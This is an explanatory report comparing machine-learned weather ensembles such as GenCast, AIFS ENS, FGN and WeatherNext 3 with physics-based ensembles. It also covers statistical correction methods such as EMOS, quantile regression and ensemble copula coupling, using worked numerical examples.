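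Machine learning can also estimate how far to trust an ensemble. In *Unraveling the sources of subseasonal predictability with machine learning*, Mârza, Domeisen and colleagues (2025) used decision trees to predict the CRPS of ECMWF's ensemble over Europe from the conditions at the start of the forecast. Their predictions were more accurate than the average score for the date and lead time, out to the seventh week. This revives Scher and Messori's idea of a confidence rating, but it supplements the ensemble instead of replacing it.

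Sacco and colleagues' main findings have therefore held up fairly well. Using past errors to estimate the uncertainty of a single forecast can give well-calibrated results, and for some quantities these can compete with a large uncorrected ensemble for several days. An ensemble still tends to be more informative at longer range and better at identifying difficult cases, although the typhoon result is an exception to the latter.

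EasyUQ and the regression network don't produce joint distributions, so they can't give the chance that two neighbouring towns flood together. Bülte and colleagues note that forecasters can draw values from the separate distributions and rearrange them to follow a pattern from past observations or from an ensemble. The pattern in past observations may not suit today's weather, and an ensemble requires the extra runs that using a single forecast was supposed to avoid.

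## The case for machine-learned ensembles

Beyond about five days, an ensemble usually gives better probabilities than a single forecast with an estimate of its error, and each of its members is a complete scenario. Either a physics model or a neural network trained on decades of past weather can generate the members, and both ECMWF and Google now run neural-network ensembles every day.

### Learning the spread from past analyses

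Schemes such as SPP represent model error by adding randomness to a physics model, and someone has to choose which quantities to perturb and by how much. The main argument for learned ensembles is that a network can learn this randomness from data.

Suppose that the analyses over France were nearly identical on 100 past days, and that thunderstorms formed within six hours on 30 of them. The outcomes may have differed because of details too small for the analyses to show, or because of slight errors in the analyses. A network that gives the same answer for all 100 days will be wrong on at least 30 of them. A network that learns the whole range of outcomes should forecast storms in about 30 percent of its ensemble members. In practice, few days match this closely, so the network has to generalise from days that are only partly similar.

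*Skillful joint probabilistic weather forecasting from marginals* (Alet, Price and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes this kind of randomness from uncertainty about the network itself, which arises because the network has only a limited number of past days to learn from. In theory, a model trained on distributions can learn the correct probabilities directly. *Seasonal forecasting using the GenCast probabilistic machine learning model* (2026) gives this as a reason to expect a more reliable ensemble than one that varies only the starting state.

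However, the network learns how analyses change, and some of that change does not come from the weather. ERA5 takes in observations in 12-hour blocks. According to *GenCast*, changes within a block vary less than changes from one block to the next, so a network trained on six-hour steps would learn from a mixture of both kinds of change. GenCast uses 12-hour steps to avoid this, although several later systems use six-hour steps.

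### Why squared error blurs a forecast

Most early learned weather models, such as Google DeepMind's GraphCast, produced one forecast and were trained to minimise its squared error, which encourages blurred forecasts. Suppose a storm will bring a wind of 20 metres per second to one of two towns, with equal probability, and leave the other calm. A forecast of 20 for one town and 0 for the other is right half the time and wrong by 20 in both towns the other half, so its average squared error is 200. A forecast of 10 for both towns is wrong by 10 in each, so its average squared error is 100. Training therefore favours the second forecast, even though the storm cannot bring a moderate wind to both towns.

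The fair CRPS instead gives a better score to members that differ. If each of two members puts the storm in a randomly chosen town, the average distance from a member to the actual wind is 10, and so is the average distance between the members. The expected score is 10 − ½ × 10 = 5. Two members that both forecast 10 everywhere score 10 − 0 = 10, which is worse.

Training on CRPS can produce sharp forecasts, but it doesn't guarantee realistic ones. Suppose a storm will hit one of two towns. An ensemble that sampled each town's wind separately would have the same expected score as one that sampled them together, though some of its members might put the storm in both towns or in neither.

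Running a blurred model from perturbed starting states doesn't produce a good ensemble, even if the model is accurate, because blurring also removes differences between the members. The GenCast researchers tried this with GraphCast. The ensemble's spread was consistently too small, and it had a better CRPS than IFS ENS, ECMWF's physics-based ensemble, in only 27 percent of comparisons, mostly at short range.

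### Turning noise into a forecast

GenCast is a diffusion model, the type of model behind many image generators. To train it, the researchers added random noise of a known strength to the change in weather between two ERA5 states 12 hours apart. The network learned to estimate the original change from the noisy version and the two preceding weather states.

To make a forecast, the computer starts with a map of pure noise. The network uses this map to estimate how the weather will change over the next 12 hours, and the computer moves the map part of the way towards that estimate. The map now contains less noise, so the network can make a better estimate, and the process repeats until no noise is left. The computer adds the finished map to the current weather to get the new state, then starts again from that state with new noise. Thirty such steps make a 15-day forecast, and repeating the whole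 forecast with different noise produces another ensemble member.

The network trains on squared error, so its first estimate is blurred. The repetition removes the blur. Suppose a quantity will turn out to be either +1 or −1, with equal probability. If the noise has a standard deviation of σ, the best estimate from a noisy value z is

tanh(z/σ²)

Suppose the noisy value is 1 and σ is 2. The best estimate is 0.24, because with so much noise either outcome is plausible. Halving the noise means moving halfway to the estimate, which gives 0.62, and the best estimate from there is 0.55. Halving the noise again gives 0.59, where the best estimate is 0.98, and the last step moves all the way to that estimate. A starting value of −1 would have ended at −0.98. Each run therefore settles close to one of the two possible outcomes, although the first estimate was near their average. GenCast does this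 for about 87 million values at once, in more and smaller steps.

*Probabilistic weather forecasting with machine learning* (Price, Sanchez-Gonzalez and colleagues, 2024), the *Nature* version of the GenCast paper, notes that earlier learned models had been less accurate and reliable than the best physics-based ensembles. The researchers trained GenCast on data up to 2018 and compared its 50-member ensembles with IFS ENS throughout 2019. GenCast had a significantly better CRPS in 97.4 percent of 1,320 combinations of quantity, height and lead time. The largest improvements, often 10 to 30 percent, came in the first three to five days.

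The 2019 test evaluated GenCast against ERA5 but IFS ENS against ECMWF's operational analysis, so the two systems had different reference data. Alet and colleagues later evaluated both IFS ENS and an operational version of GenCast against the operational analysis for 2023, and GenCast's advantage remained.

A related method turns a single learned forecast into a range of realistic weather states. *ArchesWeatherGen* (Couairon, Singh and colleagues, 2026) does this with flow matching, a variant of diffusion. The system beat IFS ENS on all the main quantities in WeatherBench, a standard set of tests for weather models.

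### Scoring two members at a time

A diffusion model has to run its network many times for every forecast step, while a model trained on the CRPS runs it only once. *AIFS-CRPS* (Lang, Alexe and colleagues, 2024) describes the CRPS-trained version of AIFS that became AIFS ENS, ECMWF's learned ensemble.

In training, two copies of the network start from the same pair of past analyses. Each copy receives its own random numbers, which a small second network converts into adjustments to the main network's internal signals, so the copies produce different forecasts for six hours later. The computer scores the pair against the actual analysis at every grid point and changes the network to improve the score. Later in training, the network continues from its own forecasts for up to 12 steps, or three days, so it also learns to limit the errors that build up. In daily use, each member receives new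 random numbers at every step.

Two members are enough to learn a distribution from, because the fair CRPS, averaged over many cases, is best when their spread is right. For two members, the score is zero if the observation lies between them, and otherwise it equals the distance from the observation to the nearer member. The average score gets worse if the members are usually too close together, because the observation often falls outside them, and if their spread is too large, because both often land far from the observation on the same side.

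However, the fair score does not penalize one member's error when every other member is exactly right. Suppose an ensemble has two members, the actual temperature is 13 degrees, and one member predicts 13. The score is zero whether the other predicts 14 degrees or 100, so training would not correct it. Exact matches are more likely in machine learning because networks often train with low-precision numbers to save computation.

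Lang and colleagues repaired this by mixing in a little of the ordinary CRPS:

almost fair CRPS = 0.95 × fair CRPS + 0.05 × ordinary CRPS

The member at 14 degrees now adds only 0.01 to the score, while the one at 100 degrees adds 1.09. The drawback is that forecasts with slightly too little spread get the best expected score. For two-member, bell-shaped forecasts centred in the right place, the best spread is 95 percent of the correct one, compared with only 38 percent under the ordinary CRPS alone.

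*AIFS ENS becomes operational*, by Lang and Magnusson, reports that NVIDIA's FourCastNet 3 and Google DeepMind's Functional Generative Networks (FGN) also adopted CRPS training, and that AIFS-CRPS gave more accurate forecasts than diffusion models in tests. Zhong, Chen and colleagues (2024) combined the CRPS with a variational autoencoder, another kind of generative model, in *FuXi-ENS*. With 48 members, FuXi-ENS had a better CRPS than ECMWF's ensemble in 98.1 percent of 360 comparisons for 2018.

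FGN differs from AIFS ENS in how it adds the noise. AIFS ENS draws separate random numbers for each point on its internal grid, whereas FGN draws only 32 numbers for the whole globe at each step. Alet and colleagues describe the effect as a small change to the network's parameters:

θ = θ* + Δε

Here θ* is the usual set of parameters, ε is the list of 32 random numbers, and Δ is a matrix that converts those numbers into changes to the parameters. The FGN paper compares this with perturbing the parameters of a physics model, as SPP does, but in FGN training determines the perturbations.

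To represent uncertainty about the network itself, Alet and colleagues trained four networks from different random starting parameters and took 14 ensemble members from each. This resembles a multi-model ensemble, although networks with the same design and training data probably share many errors.

In a test on 2023, FGN had a better CRPS than GenCast in 99.9 percent of comparisons, by 6.5 percent on average. Model size wasn't the main reason. Each of FGN's four networks is about three times as large as GenCast's, but a smaller version with only one network still beat GenCast in almost every comparison.

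### AIFS ENS in daily use

AIFS ENS became operational on 1 July 2025. ECMWF trained the first version on ERA5 data for 1979 to 2017 and then on its own operational analyses for 2016 to 2023. The grid spacing is about 30 km, compared with 9 km for IFS ENS. AIFS ENS produces 51 members four times a day, each covering 15 days. One member is a control forecast, as in IFS ENS, but like the other members, it receives random numbers during the forecast, so it is another possible outcome and not a best estimate.

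Lang and colleagues tested the research version on February to September 2024, which came after its training period. For most quantities in the lower and middle atmosphere, its forecasts were 5 to 20 percent better than those of IFS ENS. Its forecasts were often worse above about 16 km, partly because the training score gave little weight to those heights.

When Lang and Magnusson checked forecasts against weather station observations, they found that AIFS ENS gave better temperature forecasts at all lead times and better rainfall forecasts for about the first week, but not better wind forecasts. It also often predicted tiny amounts of rain in deserts, and after the seventh day its forecasts sometimes became far too cold in high mountains and around the Red Sea. A model can therefore score well on average and still produce weather that a forecaster would immediately recognise as wrong.

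ECMWF's assessment of 2025 is broadly consistent with the earlier tests. Haiden and Chevallier report that errors in the medium range, roughly three to fifteen days ahead, were typically 5 to 15 percent lower for ECMWF's learned forecasts than for its physics-based ones. That figure covers both AIFS ENS and AIFS Single, which produces one forecast. Rainfall forecasts improved by about 10 percent, enough to give the same accuracy half a day to a day further ahead. Forecasts of tropical cyclone position also improved, but forecasts of intensity did not. ECMWF's advisory committee noted that the learned forecasts changed less from one run to the next.

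ECMWF ran AIFS ENS and IFS ENS on the same days, and it has little reason to favour AIFS ENS because it also builds the physics model. This makes the result more convincing than a developer's comparison with a rival system. However, ECMWF did not apply a full statistical correction to IFS ENS in these comparisons, and Lang and Magnusson found that part of AIFS ENS's advantage came from smaller biases.

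Version 2 replaced the first version on 12 May 2026. It has the same grid spacing but was trained on ERA5 data up to 2022 and more recent operational analyses. It also adds forecasts of ocean waves and snow cover. ECMWF (2026) replaced the almost fair CRPS with a multi-scale loss, which scores the forecast at several spatial scales.

### Do the members spread by the right amount?

A better CRPS could come entirely from a more accurate ensemble mean, so the case for learned ensembles also depends on their calibration. GenCast's ratio of spread to error was usually close to 1 and its rank histograms were mostly flat. Its calibration was generally as good as that of IFS ENS or better. FGN's ratio was also close to 1 out to 15 days, and slightly better than GenCast's in the first week. FuXi-ENS had a ratio closer to 1 than ECMWF's ensemble on the first day.

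GenCast was trained only on single 12-hour steps, so its spread was not fitted to errors a week or two ahead. It makes a 15-day forecast by repeating that step 30 times, with new noise each time. The spread still matches the errors at those ranges, which is good evidence that the network learned how uncertainty grows, at least on average.

The evidence is weaker at short range because these tests used analyses as the truth. An ensemble can therefore have a ratio of 1 on the first day and still be overconfident about the real weather.

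AIFS ENS has a different problem in that its spread outside the tropics is larger than its error for several quantities, especially the large-scale pressure pattern about 5.5 km up. For this pattern, Lang and colleagues found that the spread matched the error less well than in IFS ENS, even though AIFS ENS was more accurate. They suspect the cause is the singular-vector perturbations, which ECMWF sized for a physics model with larger errors. In their first tests, changing the size of the starting perturbations improved the match.

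The training may also make the spread too large. AIFS ENS trains from a single unperturbed analysis, so its random numbers have to account for some of the error in that analysis as well as for model error. In daily use, the members also start from perturbed analyses, which may count the starting error twice. Suppose the starting error contributes a variance of 4 and model error a variance of 5. If the network has learned the full variance of 9, adding the starting error again makes it 13, and the spread is 3.6 instead of 3. Lang and colleagues note that training with perturbed analyses should in principle help the network separate the two errors.

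FGN avoids this double counting because all its members start from the same analyses. GenCast also worked fairly well without starting perturbations, although adding them improved its forecasts beyond the shortest lead times. A learned ensemble can therefore produce much of its spread without a separate estimate of the starting error. But that spread may blend starting error with model error, in which case a forecaster couldn't use it to judge whether better observations or a better model would help more.

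Learned ensembles can also become overconfident. A network usually makes smaller errors on its training data than on new weather, so one that learns to match its spread to its training errors will have too little spread in real forecasts. Rasp and colleagues found this to be a concern when they built WeatherNext 3, which is larger than Google's earlier systems.

Rasp and colleagues addressed this with dropout, which switches off a random part of the network. During training, both members use the same reduced network, so the differences between them can't come from dropout. During a forecast, each member uses a different one, which adds spread. This worked well enough for the main quantities, but the spread for the intensity and size of tropical cyclones was still smaller than in WeatherNext 2. They suggest that the larger network may have fitted the limited cyclone data too closely.

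A network learns the effects of model error only partly from data. It learns the errors it makes on past weather, but its designers still have to add something, such as dropout, to account for the errors it will make on new weather. Choosing how much dropout to use is similar to a physics modeller's choice of how much noise to add.

### Newer systems from Google

In November 2025, Google's *WeatherNext 2* announced an operational system that uses the FGN method. WeatherNext 3 followed in September 2026 with 64 members, hourly forecasts and a grid of about 10 km for conditions near the ground. Its medium-range forecasts of conditions higher in the atmosphere were roughly 5 percent better than those of WeatherNext 2. Rasp and colleagues equate this with six extra hours of useful forecast, and note that traditional forecasting has gained about one day per decade.

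They also compared WeatherNext 3 with version 2 of AIFS ENS, using forecasts from 1 July to 11 August 2026. In the first week of the forecasts, WeatherNext 3 was about 10 percent better on average for quantities above the surface. Six summer weeks are a small sample, and each system was scored against a slightly different version of the analysis. But neither system could have trained on the weather it was forecasting, because both sets of training data ended earlier. Google's *Introducing WeatherNext 3, our most advanced and accurate global weather AI model* also cites live evaluations by an outside company, Brightband, that ranked the system first.

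WeatherNext 3 is also better calibrated for rain. Against satellite estimates, both IFS ENS and WeatherNext 2 were overconfident about whether at least 1 mm would fall in six hours, while WeatherNext 3's probabilities matched the observed frequencies well throughout the 15 days. However, it had trained on the same satellite product, which gave it an advantage. Its rainfall forecasts also had a better CRPS against rain gauges, by up to 10 percent at short range. This improvement is smaller, but it comes from a more independent test.

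### Two to six weeks ahead

Forecasts lose most of the information about the starting state within about two weeks. Beyond that, they depend on slower patterns such as the Madden–Julian Oscillation, a region of thunderstorms that travels eastwards around the tropics over one to two months. Small biases also have time to build up, so this range is a hard test for a model trained on steps of a few hours.

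Lang and colleagues tested a coarser version of AIFS-CRPS on 260 starting dates from 2018 to 2022, with eight members per forecast. Its raw forecasts were generally better than those of the physics-based ensemble. But forecasts several weeks ahead are usually expressed as departures from the model's own average climate, which removes most of the bias. Measured this way, AIFS-CRPS was clearly better for many quantities only in weeks two and three. After that the two systems were about equal, except that AIFS-CRPS was somewhat worse in the tropics in week six. Much of its raw advantage therefore came from having smaller biases, and a correction could have removed the physics-based ensemble's larger ones.

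ECMWF has since built a learned model specifically for this range. *AIFS-SUBS* (2026), published on 4 December, describes an experimental system with a grid spacing of about 110 km. The model advances 24 hours at a time, so it reaches the end of week six in 42 steps instead of the 168 that AIFS ENS would need, which gives errors fewer chances to accumulate. It also includes more levels in the stratosphere, where a sudden warming can affect the weather below for weeks.

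ECMWF kept 2007 to 2011 out of the training data for testing, because the events that make these forecasts possible happen only a few times a year. From week two to week six, AIFS-SUBS matched the physics-based ensemble's probabilistic skill and had markedly smaller biases. It also gave useful forecasts of the thunderstorm activity in the Madden–Julian Oscillation for about eight days longer than the physics-based ensemble did. The earlier test showed that smaller biases matter less once forecasters correct for them, so the oscillation result is stronger evidence that the model has learned something about how the atmosphere behaves.

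ECMWF also runs an international competition, endorsed by the World Meteorological Organization, for learned forecasts at this range. ECMWF's *AI Weather Quest* (2026) announced a webinar on 24 September to present the rankings after the first year, with leading teams from China, Europe and the United States. The announcement gives no scores, so it doesn't show how the entries compared with physics-based ensembles.

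### What still comes from physics

All of these systems replace the physics model but keep the ensemble. Their success is strong evidence that members don't have to come from a physics model, but it doesn't undermine the need for an ensemble. Because extra members are easy to produce, forecasters may even use larger ensembles.

The physics model also remains essential to the analyses. Lang and colleagues acknowledge that AIFS-CRPS and GenCast depend on ECMWF's physics-based analyses for training and for starting their forecasts, and that attempts to work directly from observations had not yet done better. WeatherNext 3 adds recent satellite images and trains partly on observations, but it still starts from a physics-based analysis. When ECMWF upgraded its physics model in May 2026, it had to replace the first version of AIFS ENS on the same day, because that version performed worse with the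 new analyses.

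## The case for statistically correcting the ensemble one has

Most tests in which learned ensembles beat ECMWF's IFS ENS compared raw forecasts, and part of the advantage came from smaller biases. Forecasters can remove many of an ensemble's biases without replacing the model, by comparing past forecasts with what happened and adjusting today's forecast for the errors that recur. This requires only forecasts and observations, so it works the same way for physics-based and learned ensembles.

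Gneiting recommended this kind of correction for ECMWF's ensemble in 2014. He cited tests in which it extended useful forecasts of temperature near the ground by two to four days. The gains tended to be larger in mountains and along coasts, where raw forecasts are poor. By comparison, better models have traditionally added about one day per decade. However, much of the error at a single weather station is a local bias, which is unusually easy to remove.

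At the time, most national weather services that used ECMWF's forecasts corrected only the bias of its single high-resolution run. Correcting the bias of every ensemble member in the same way isn't enough, because the members remain too close together.

### A correction with four numbers

Ensemble model output statistics (EMOS), which Gneiting and his colleagues introduced in 2005, replaces the members with a complete probability distribution. For temperature, the distribution is a bell curve with

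mean = a + b × (ensemble mean)

variance = c + d × (ensemble variance)

The numbers a and b correct the bias, c adds the same uncertainty every day, and d rescales the uncertainty that the ensemble predicts. A computer searches for the four values that would have given the lowest average CRPS over a set of past forecasts.

In the earlier example, a 90 percent interval covered only 70 percent of outcomes. The ensemble had a spread of 2 degrees, observations were on average 1 degree warmer than the forecast, and model error added a variance of 5. With enough past cases, the fit would give a = 1, b = 1, c = 5 and d = 1. If the ensemble mean is 12 degrees, the corrected forecast is centred on 13 and has a variance of 5 + 2² = 9, or a standard deviation of 3. Its 90 percent interval runs from 8.1 to 17.9 degrees and contains the truth 90 percent of the time.

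The expected CRPS falls 9 percent, from 1.86 to 1.69 degrees. Removing the bias alone would achieve about two thirds of that improvement but raise the coverage only to 73 percent, so the forecast would still be badly overconfident.

The corrected spread still changes from day to day. With the same four numbers, an ensemble spread of 1 degree becomes 2.4, and a spread of 4 becomes 4.6. If past errors had been no larger on days when the members were more scattered, the fitted d would have been close to zero, and every day would have had nearly the same corrected spread. EMOS can therefore give little weight to an uninformative spread, but it can't separate risky days from safe ones any better than the ensemble does.

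EMOS also requires the forecaster to choose the shape of the distribution. Wind speed can't be negative, so forecasters often use a bell curve cut off at zero. Rainfall needs a distribution that gives some probability to exactly zero. A curve with one peak does badly when the members split into two groups. In Ehrendorfer's example, where the variable settles at either +1 or −1, a bell curve would be centred between them, on a value that never occurs. Bayesian model averaging, the other method that Gneiting recommended, places a small distribution around each corrected member and adds them up, so the result can have two peaks.

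### Percentiles and neural networks

Quantile regression predicts percentiles directly, so it doesn't require choosing a shape for the distribution. The 90th percentile of wind speed, for example, is the value that the wind will exceed one time in ten. The method estimates it by minimising a lopsided penalty called the pinball loss, which is 0.9 times the distance if the wind is above the forecast value and 0.1 times the distance if it is below. If the forecast is 10 metres per second, a wind of 12 has a penalty of 1.8 and a wind of 8 has a penalty of 0.2. Raising the forecast slightly reduces the penalty when the wind is above it and increases the penalty when the wind is below it, and the two effects balance when one case in ten is above.

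Percentiles fitted separately can contradict one another, for instance when the 80th comes out higher than the 90th. Kocsis and Baran (2026), in *AI and physics-based weather forecasting*, add constraints that prevent this. The method also requires estimating many more parameters than EMOS, so it needs more past cases.

Neural networks can use more information about the situation. In *Neural networks for post-processing ensemble weather forecasts*, Rasp and Lerch (2018) believed they were the first to correct an ensemble with a neural network. Their network received the mean and spread of ECMWF's 50 members for temperature, cloud, wind, soil moisture and other quantities, along with the location and height of the weather station. It also learned two numbers for each station, which could represent local peculiarities that nobody had measured. It produced the mean and standard deviation of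 a bell curve and was trained to minimize the CRPS.

They tested it on two-day temperature forecasts for about 500 German stations in 2016. The table gives the average CRPS in degrees for corrections trained on one year and on nine years of past forecasts.

| Forecast | Trained on 2015 | Trained on 2007–2015 |
|---|---|---|
| Raw ensemble | 1.16 | 1.16 |
| EMOS, same formula everywhere | 1.01 | 1.00 |
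| EMOS, separate formula for each station | 0.90 | 0.90 |
| EMOS for each station, with extra weather variables | 0.85 | 0.80 |
| Quantile regression forest | 0.95 | 0.81 |
| Neural network | 0.82 | 0.78 |

The quantile regression forest sorts past days into groups with similar forecasts and bases its prediction on the temperatures observed in the groups that match the current forecast. It needed the longer record to be competitive. Simple EMOS hardly benefited from the eight extra years of data because it has so few parameters to estimate.

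The raw ensemble was a weak baseline in this test. Its forecasts were archived at a grid spacing of roughly 35 to 55 km, and nobody had adjusted them for the difference between each station's height and the model's terrain height. After the temperature forecast, these heights were among the most useful inputs to the correction. Much of the 33 percent improvement therefore came from better information about each station's location, and less from a better estimate of the day's uncertainty.

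The ensemble's spread was about half its typical error, and its correlation with the size of the error across individual forecasts was 0.15. The network raised the ratio of spread to error to 0.95, but shuffling the ensemble's temperature spread between cases hardly affected the network's score. So the ensemble's estimate of uncertainty was of little use for forecasting temperature at German stations two days ahead. This is some evidence that a corrected single forecast would have done almost as well at that range, though Rasp and Lerch didn't test one.

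In *Machine learning methods for postprocessing ensemble forecasts of wind gusts*, Schulz and Lerch (2021) extended the approach to gusts with three networks that differ in how they describe the forecast distribution. Citing this work and a 2026 comparison, Kocsis and Baran write that machine learning usually outperforms traditional corrections. Newer networks can also adjust the members themselves. PoET, for example, takes in a whole physics-based ensemble and corrects all its members at once.

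### Wind forecasts at 9,246 stations

Kocsis and Baran examined whether the choice between a physics-based and a learned ensemble still matters after both receive the same correction. They compared IFS ENS with the first version of AIFS ENS on wind speed 10 metres above the ground, at lead times from one to 15 days. Their data covered July to November 2025, the first five months in which both ensembles were operational, and came from the 9,246 of 16,367 weather stations that had nearly complete records.

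They corrected each ensemble with EMOS and with quantile regression, training both on the previous 60 days. They fitted EMOS separately at each station. Quantile regression needed more data, so they sorted the stations into 100 groups with similar winds and forecast errors and fitted one model to each group. The first 60 days were used only for training, so the scores cover the 79 days starting on 13 September.

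The raw IFS ENS forecasts were better at every lead time, by about 4 percent in CRPS. But both raw ensembles were strongly underdispersive and scored worse than a forecast made from the last 50 wind readings at the same station. This can happen because the wind at a station depends on nearby hills, trees and buildings that a weather model can't resolve. Up to day 11, both ensembles were significantly better after correction than the forecast from recent readings, so the models did contain useful information about the coming weather.

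The correction also removed most of the difference between the two ensembles.

| Forecast | AIFS ENS compared with IFS ENS, day 1 | AIFS ENS compared with IFS ENS, day 10 | Stations with a significant difference, day 1 | Stations with a significant difference, day 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Raw | 4.6% worse | 3.7% worse | 64% | 53% |
| After EMOS | 2.7% worse | 0.1% better | 25% | 16% |
| After quantile regression | 2.8% worse | equal | 26% | 19% |

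After correction with EMOS, IFS ENS kept a significant lead over AIFS ENS for the first four days and on day 15. AIFS ENS was very slightly ahead from day 5 to day 12, but not significantly. The rank histograms of the two corrected ensembles were almost indistinguishable.

The averages hide a lot of local variation. On the first day, raw IFS ENS was significantly better at about 35 percent of all stations and raw AIFS ENS at about 29 percent. In the tropics, corrected AIFS ENS was significantly better at more stations than corrected IFS ENS was at every lead time. A national weather service would therefore learn more from testing both ensembles at its own stations than from the global average.

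EMOS had the lower CRPS for the first week, though the difference was significant for only three or four days. Quantile regression was better calibrated throughout, and beyond a week it was significantly better at forecasting the 95th percentile, which matters to users concerned about strong winds. Both corrections left some underdispersion.

These results come from a single autumn, too short a record for the neural networks that would probably have corrected the forecasts better. They are still good evidence that a forecaster who applies a correction can use either ensemble for wind beyond the first few days. They don't show that the forecaster needs an ensemble, because Kocsis and Baran did not compare the ensembles with a corrected forecast from a single model run.

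### Why the wind results conflict

AIFS ENS did better in ECMWF's own early tests. Kocsis and Baran point out that in the results Lang and colleagues published for February to September 2024, AIFS ENS forecast wind at weather stations significantly better than IFS ENS in the tropics and northern extratropics, and worse only in the far south. But Kocsis and Baran found that raw IFS ENS did better at more stations in all three regions.

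They suggest that ECMWF's stations may have been more evenly distributed than their own, over 80 percent of which were in the northern region. That imbalance certainly affects the global average, but it can't explain why the results also differ within the region.

IFS ENS has a finer grid than AIFS ENS, which gives it an advantage for local winds. The grids were the same in both tests, so they can't explain the disagreement on their own either. The difference in grid spacing might matter more because Kocsis and Baran matched each station to the nearest grid point. Google's tests of WeatherNext 3 found that this hurts coarser forecasts more than interpolation does. On the 30 km grid of AIFS ENS, the nearest point can be about 20 km away.

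A more convincing explanation is that IFS ENS had improved in the meantime. The tests by Lang and colleagues ended before the November 2024 upgrade, which improved the CRPS of day-ahead forecasts of near-surface wind by 12 percent in the northern winter. That is much more than the 4 percent gap in the later comparison. ECMWF also reports that the upgrade reduced large wind errors in the ensemble.

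The upgrade is probably not the whole explanation. Lang and Magnusson found that IFS ENS forecast wind at stations better than AIFS ENS over the year to March 2025, and the old version of IFS ENS was still running for about two thirds of that year. AIFS ENS was better for temperature in the same tests, so the wind result doesn't show that physics-based ensembles are generally better near the ground.

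### Correcting forecasts three and four weeks ahead

In the wind comparison, correction removed most of a physics-based ensemble's advantage. It also removed most of a learned ensemble's advantage in forecasts several weeks ahead. When Lang and colleagues measured AIFS-CRPS and the physics-based ensemble as departures from their own average climates, the two performed about equally well after week three.

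ECMWF's routine correction at this range compares each forecast with the model's reforecasts. Suppose the warmest fifth of weeks in some region begins at 20 degrees, but the model has a cold bias, so its own warmest fifth begins at 18. A member that forecasts 19 degrees then counts as a forecast of an unusually warm week. The correction removes the bias, but the probabilities remain too confident if the members agree too closely.

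*Advancing Subseasonal Forecasting with Machine Learning* (Guan, Mouatadid and colleagues, 2026) proposes a more ambitious method, probabilistic bias correction. It takes the share of ensemble members that fall in each fifth of the past climate's distribution, treats these shares as probabilities, and corrects them in two ways. One learns adjustments for each place, time of year and threshold from past errors. The other blends the forecast with recent observations and the long-term climate, and the method then averages the two results. It can use any ensemble and retrains every day with only the data that would have been available on that date.

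On the skill scale used here, 0 means no better than the long-term climate and 1 is perfect. For ECMWF's physics-based ensemble from 2016 to 2024, the routine correction scored between 0.06 and 0.11 for temperature and pressure in weeks three and four, and close to zero for rain. The new method raised the temperature scores by 26 to 37 percent and the pressure scores by 16 to 32 percent, and it made the rain forecasts consistently better than climate. The percentages look large because the starting scores were so low, and even the improved scores were below 0.15.

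It helped learned forecasts too. It doubled the average skill of AIFS-SUBS, ECMWF's learned model for this range, which had been 0.03 in 2025. It also improved all the PoET forecasts, which a neural network had already corrected, although the gain for temperature was only 5 to 7 percent.

The best evidence comes from the AI Weather Quest, ECMWF's forecasting competition, because entrants had to submit their forecasts before the weather happened. Guan and colleagues entered a combination of corrected forecasts from ECMWF's physics-based ensemble and PoET. In September to November 2025, it came first for temperature, pressure and rain in both forecast weeks. It beat 34 other teams, three versions of AIFS and the corrected physics-based ensembles of six weather centres. All six ensembles were worse than climatology for rain, while the winning entry scored 0.06 to 0.07.

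The winning entry depended on a physics-based ensemble, since PoET also starts from ECMWF's. Its win is therefore evidence that learned models have not yet made such ensembles obsolete at this range, but it is weaker evidence that correcting for past errors alone improves forecasts. When Guan and colleagues tested the two corrections separately on the physics-based ensemble, the one that blends in recent observations and climate helped more, so part of the improvement came from information the forecast had not fully used.

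### When past errors are a poor guide

Corrections are least reliable for rare events. A quantile regression forest can never predict a temperature above the highest one in its training data, and Gneiting notes the same limitation in other methods that reuse past observations directly. EMOS can give some probability to a record, but the amount depends on the assumed shape of the probability distribution, and there are few past extremes to check that shape against. In a 60-day training period, the wind exceeds its 95th percentile about three times. Kocsis and Baran found that extremely strong winds in the training data sometimes produced absurd EMOS formulas, and they had to add a penalty to keep the numbers in the formulas reasonable.

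A correction can still help with moderately rare events if it has enough cases to learn from. Guan and colleagues retrained their correction to predict the wettest 5 percent of weeks and tested it around catalogued floods from 2016 to 2026. The raw physics-based ensemble had a skill of 0.04 to 0.06. ECMWF's routine correction reduced this to almost zero, while the new method increased it by 76 to 92 percent. But about one week in 20 is that wet, so the result is weak evidence about floods that occur once a century.

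Upgrades to the forecast model cause a different problem, because the new model's errors differ from the old one's. Suppose a model has been 1 degree too cold and an upgrade removes the bias. A correction fitted to the previous 60 days will at first make every forecast 1 degree too warm, and after 30 days forecasts will still be about half a degree too warm. Both ensembles in the wind comparison changed in May 2026, and ECMWF (2026) plans the next version of the physics model for the second quarter of 2027.

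Reforecasts solve this for a physics-based ensemble by providing years of past errors from the current version, though they require extra model runs. They are less suitable for a learned ensemble, because a correction fitted to the network's unusually small errors in its training years would leave the forecasts overconfident. The first version of AIFS ENS trained on data up to 2023, which left fewer than two years of unseen weather by the time it became operational. Developers can hold back some years for fitting the correction, but the network then has less data to learn from.

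A long archive of forecasts may be useful for training even if it spans several model versions. Rasp and Lerch trained a network on nine years of ECMWF's real-time forecasts, during which the model changed repeatedly, and it did better than when trained on one year of forecasts from a more recent model.

### Restoring the links between places

EMOS and other methods that correct each location separately produce only a marginal distribution for each one, so they discard the original ensemble's information about how the weather at different locations varies together.

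Forecasters can put this information back using a theorem that Abe Sklar proved in 1959. Any joint distribution consists of its marginals and a copula, which describes how the quantities vary together. Forecasters can therefore keep the corrected marginals and take the copula from another source.

Ensemble copula coupling takes the rank order of the members in each place from the raw ensemble. Suppose three members forecast 2, 5 and 9 mm of rain in one town and 1, 8 and 4 mm in another. Correction gives three equally likely values for each town, 4, 10 and 20 mm in the first and 3, 9 and 18 mm in the second. The first member had the lowest value in both towns, so it gets 4 and 3. The second had the middle value in the first town and the highest in the second, so it gets 10 and 18. The third gets 20 and 9. Each town keeps its corrected values, and each member again describes one possible day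 across both towns.

The Schaake shuffle takes the order from past observations. The forecaster picks three past dates and ranks them by the rain that fell in each town. If the dates rank the same way in both towns, the corrected pairs are 4 and 3 mm, 10 and 9 mm, and 20 and 18 mm. Suppose the towns share a river that floods when their combined rain exceeds 35 mm. One of these three members then produces a flood, whereas none did with ensemble copula coupling, even though each town's three corrected values are the same under both methods.

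The example shows that the corrected forecasts depend heavily on where the order comes from. Ensemble copula coupling uses today's weather situation, but *Generative machine learning methods for multivariate ensemble post-processing* (2022) points out that it assumes the raw ensemble is informative about how the places vary together. If the model always makes storms too large, they will be too large in the corrected forecasts as well. The Schaake shuffle takes the order from past observations and, given a long enough archive, can create as many members as the forecaster wants.

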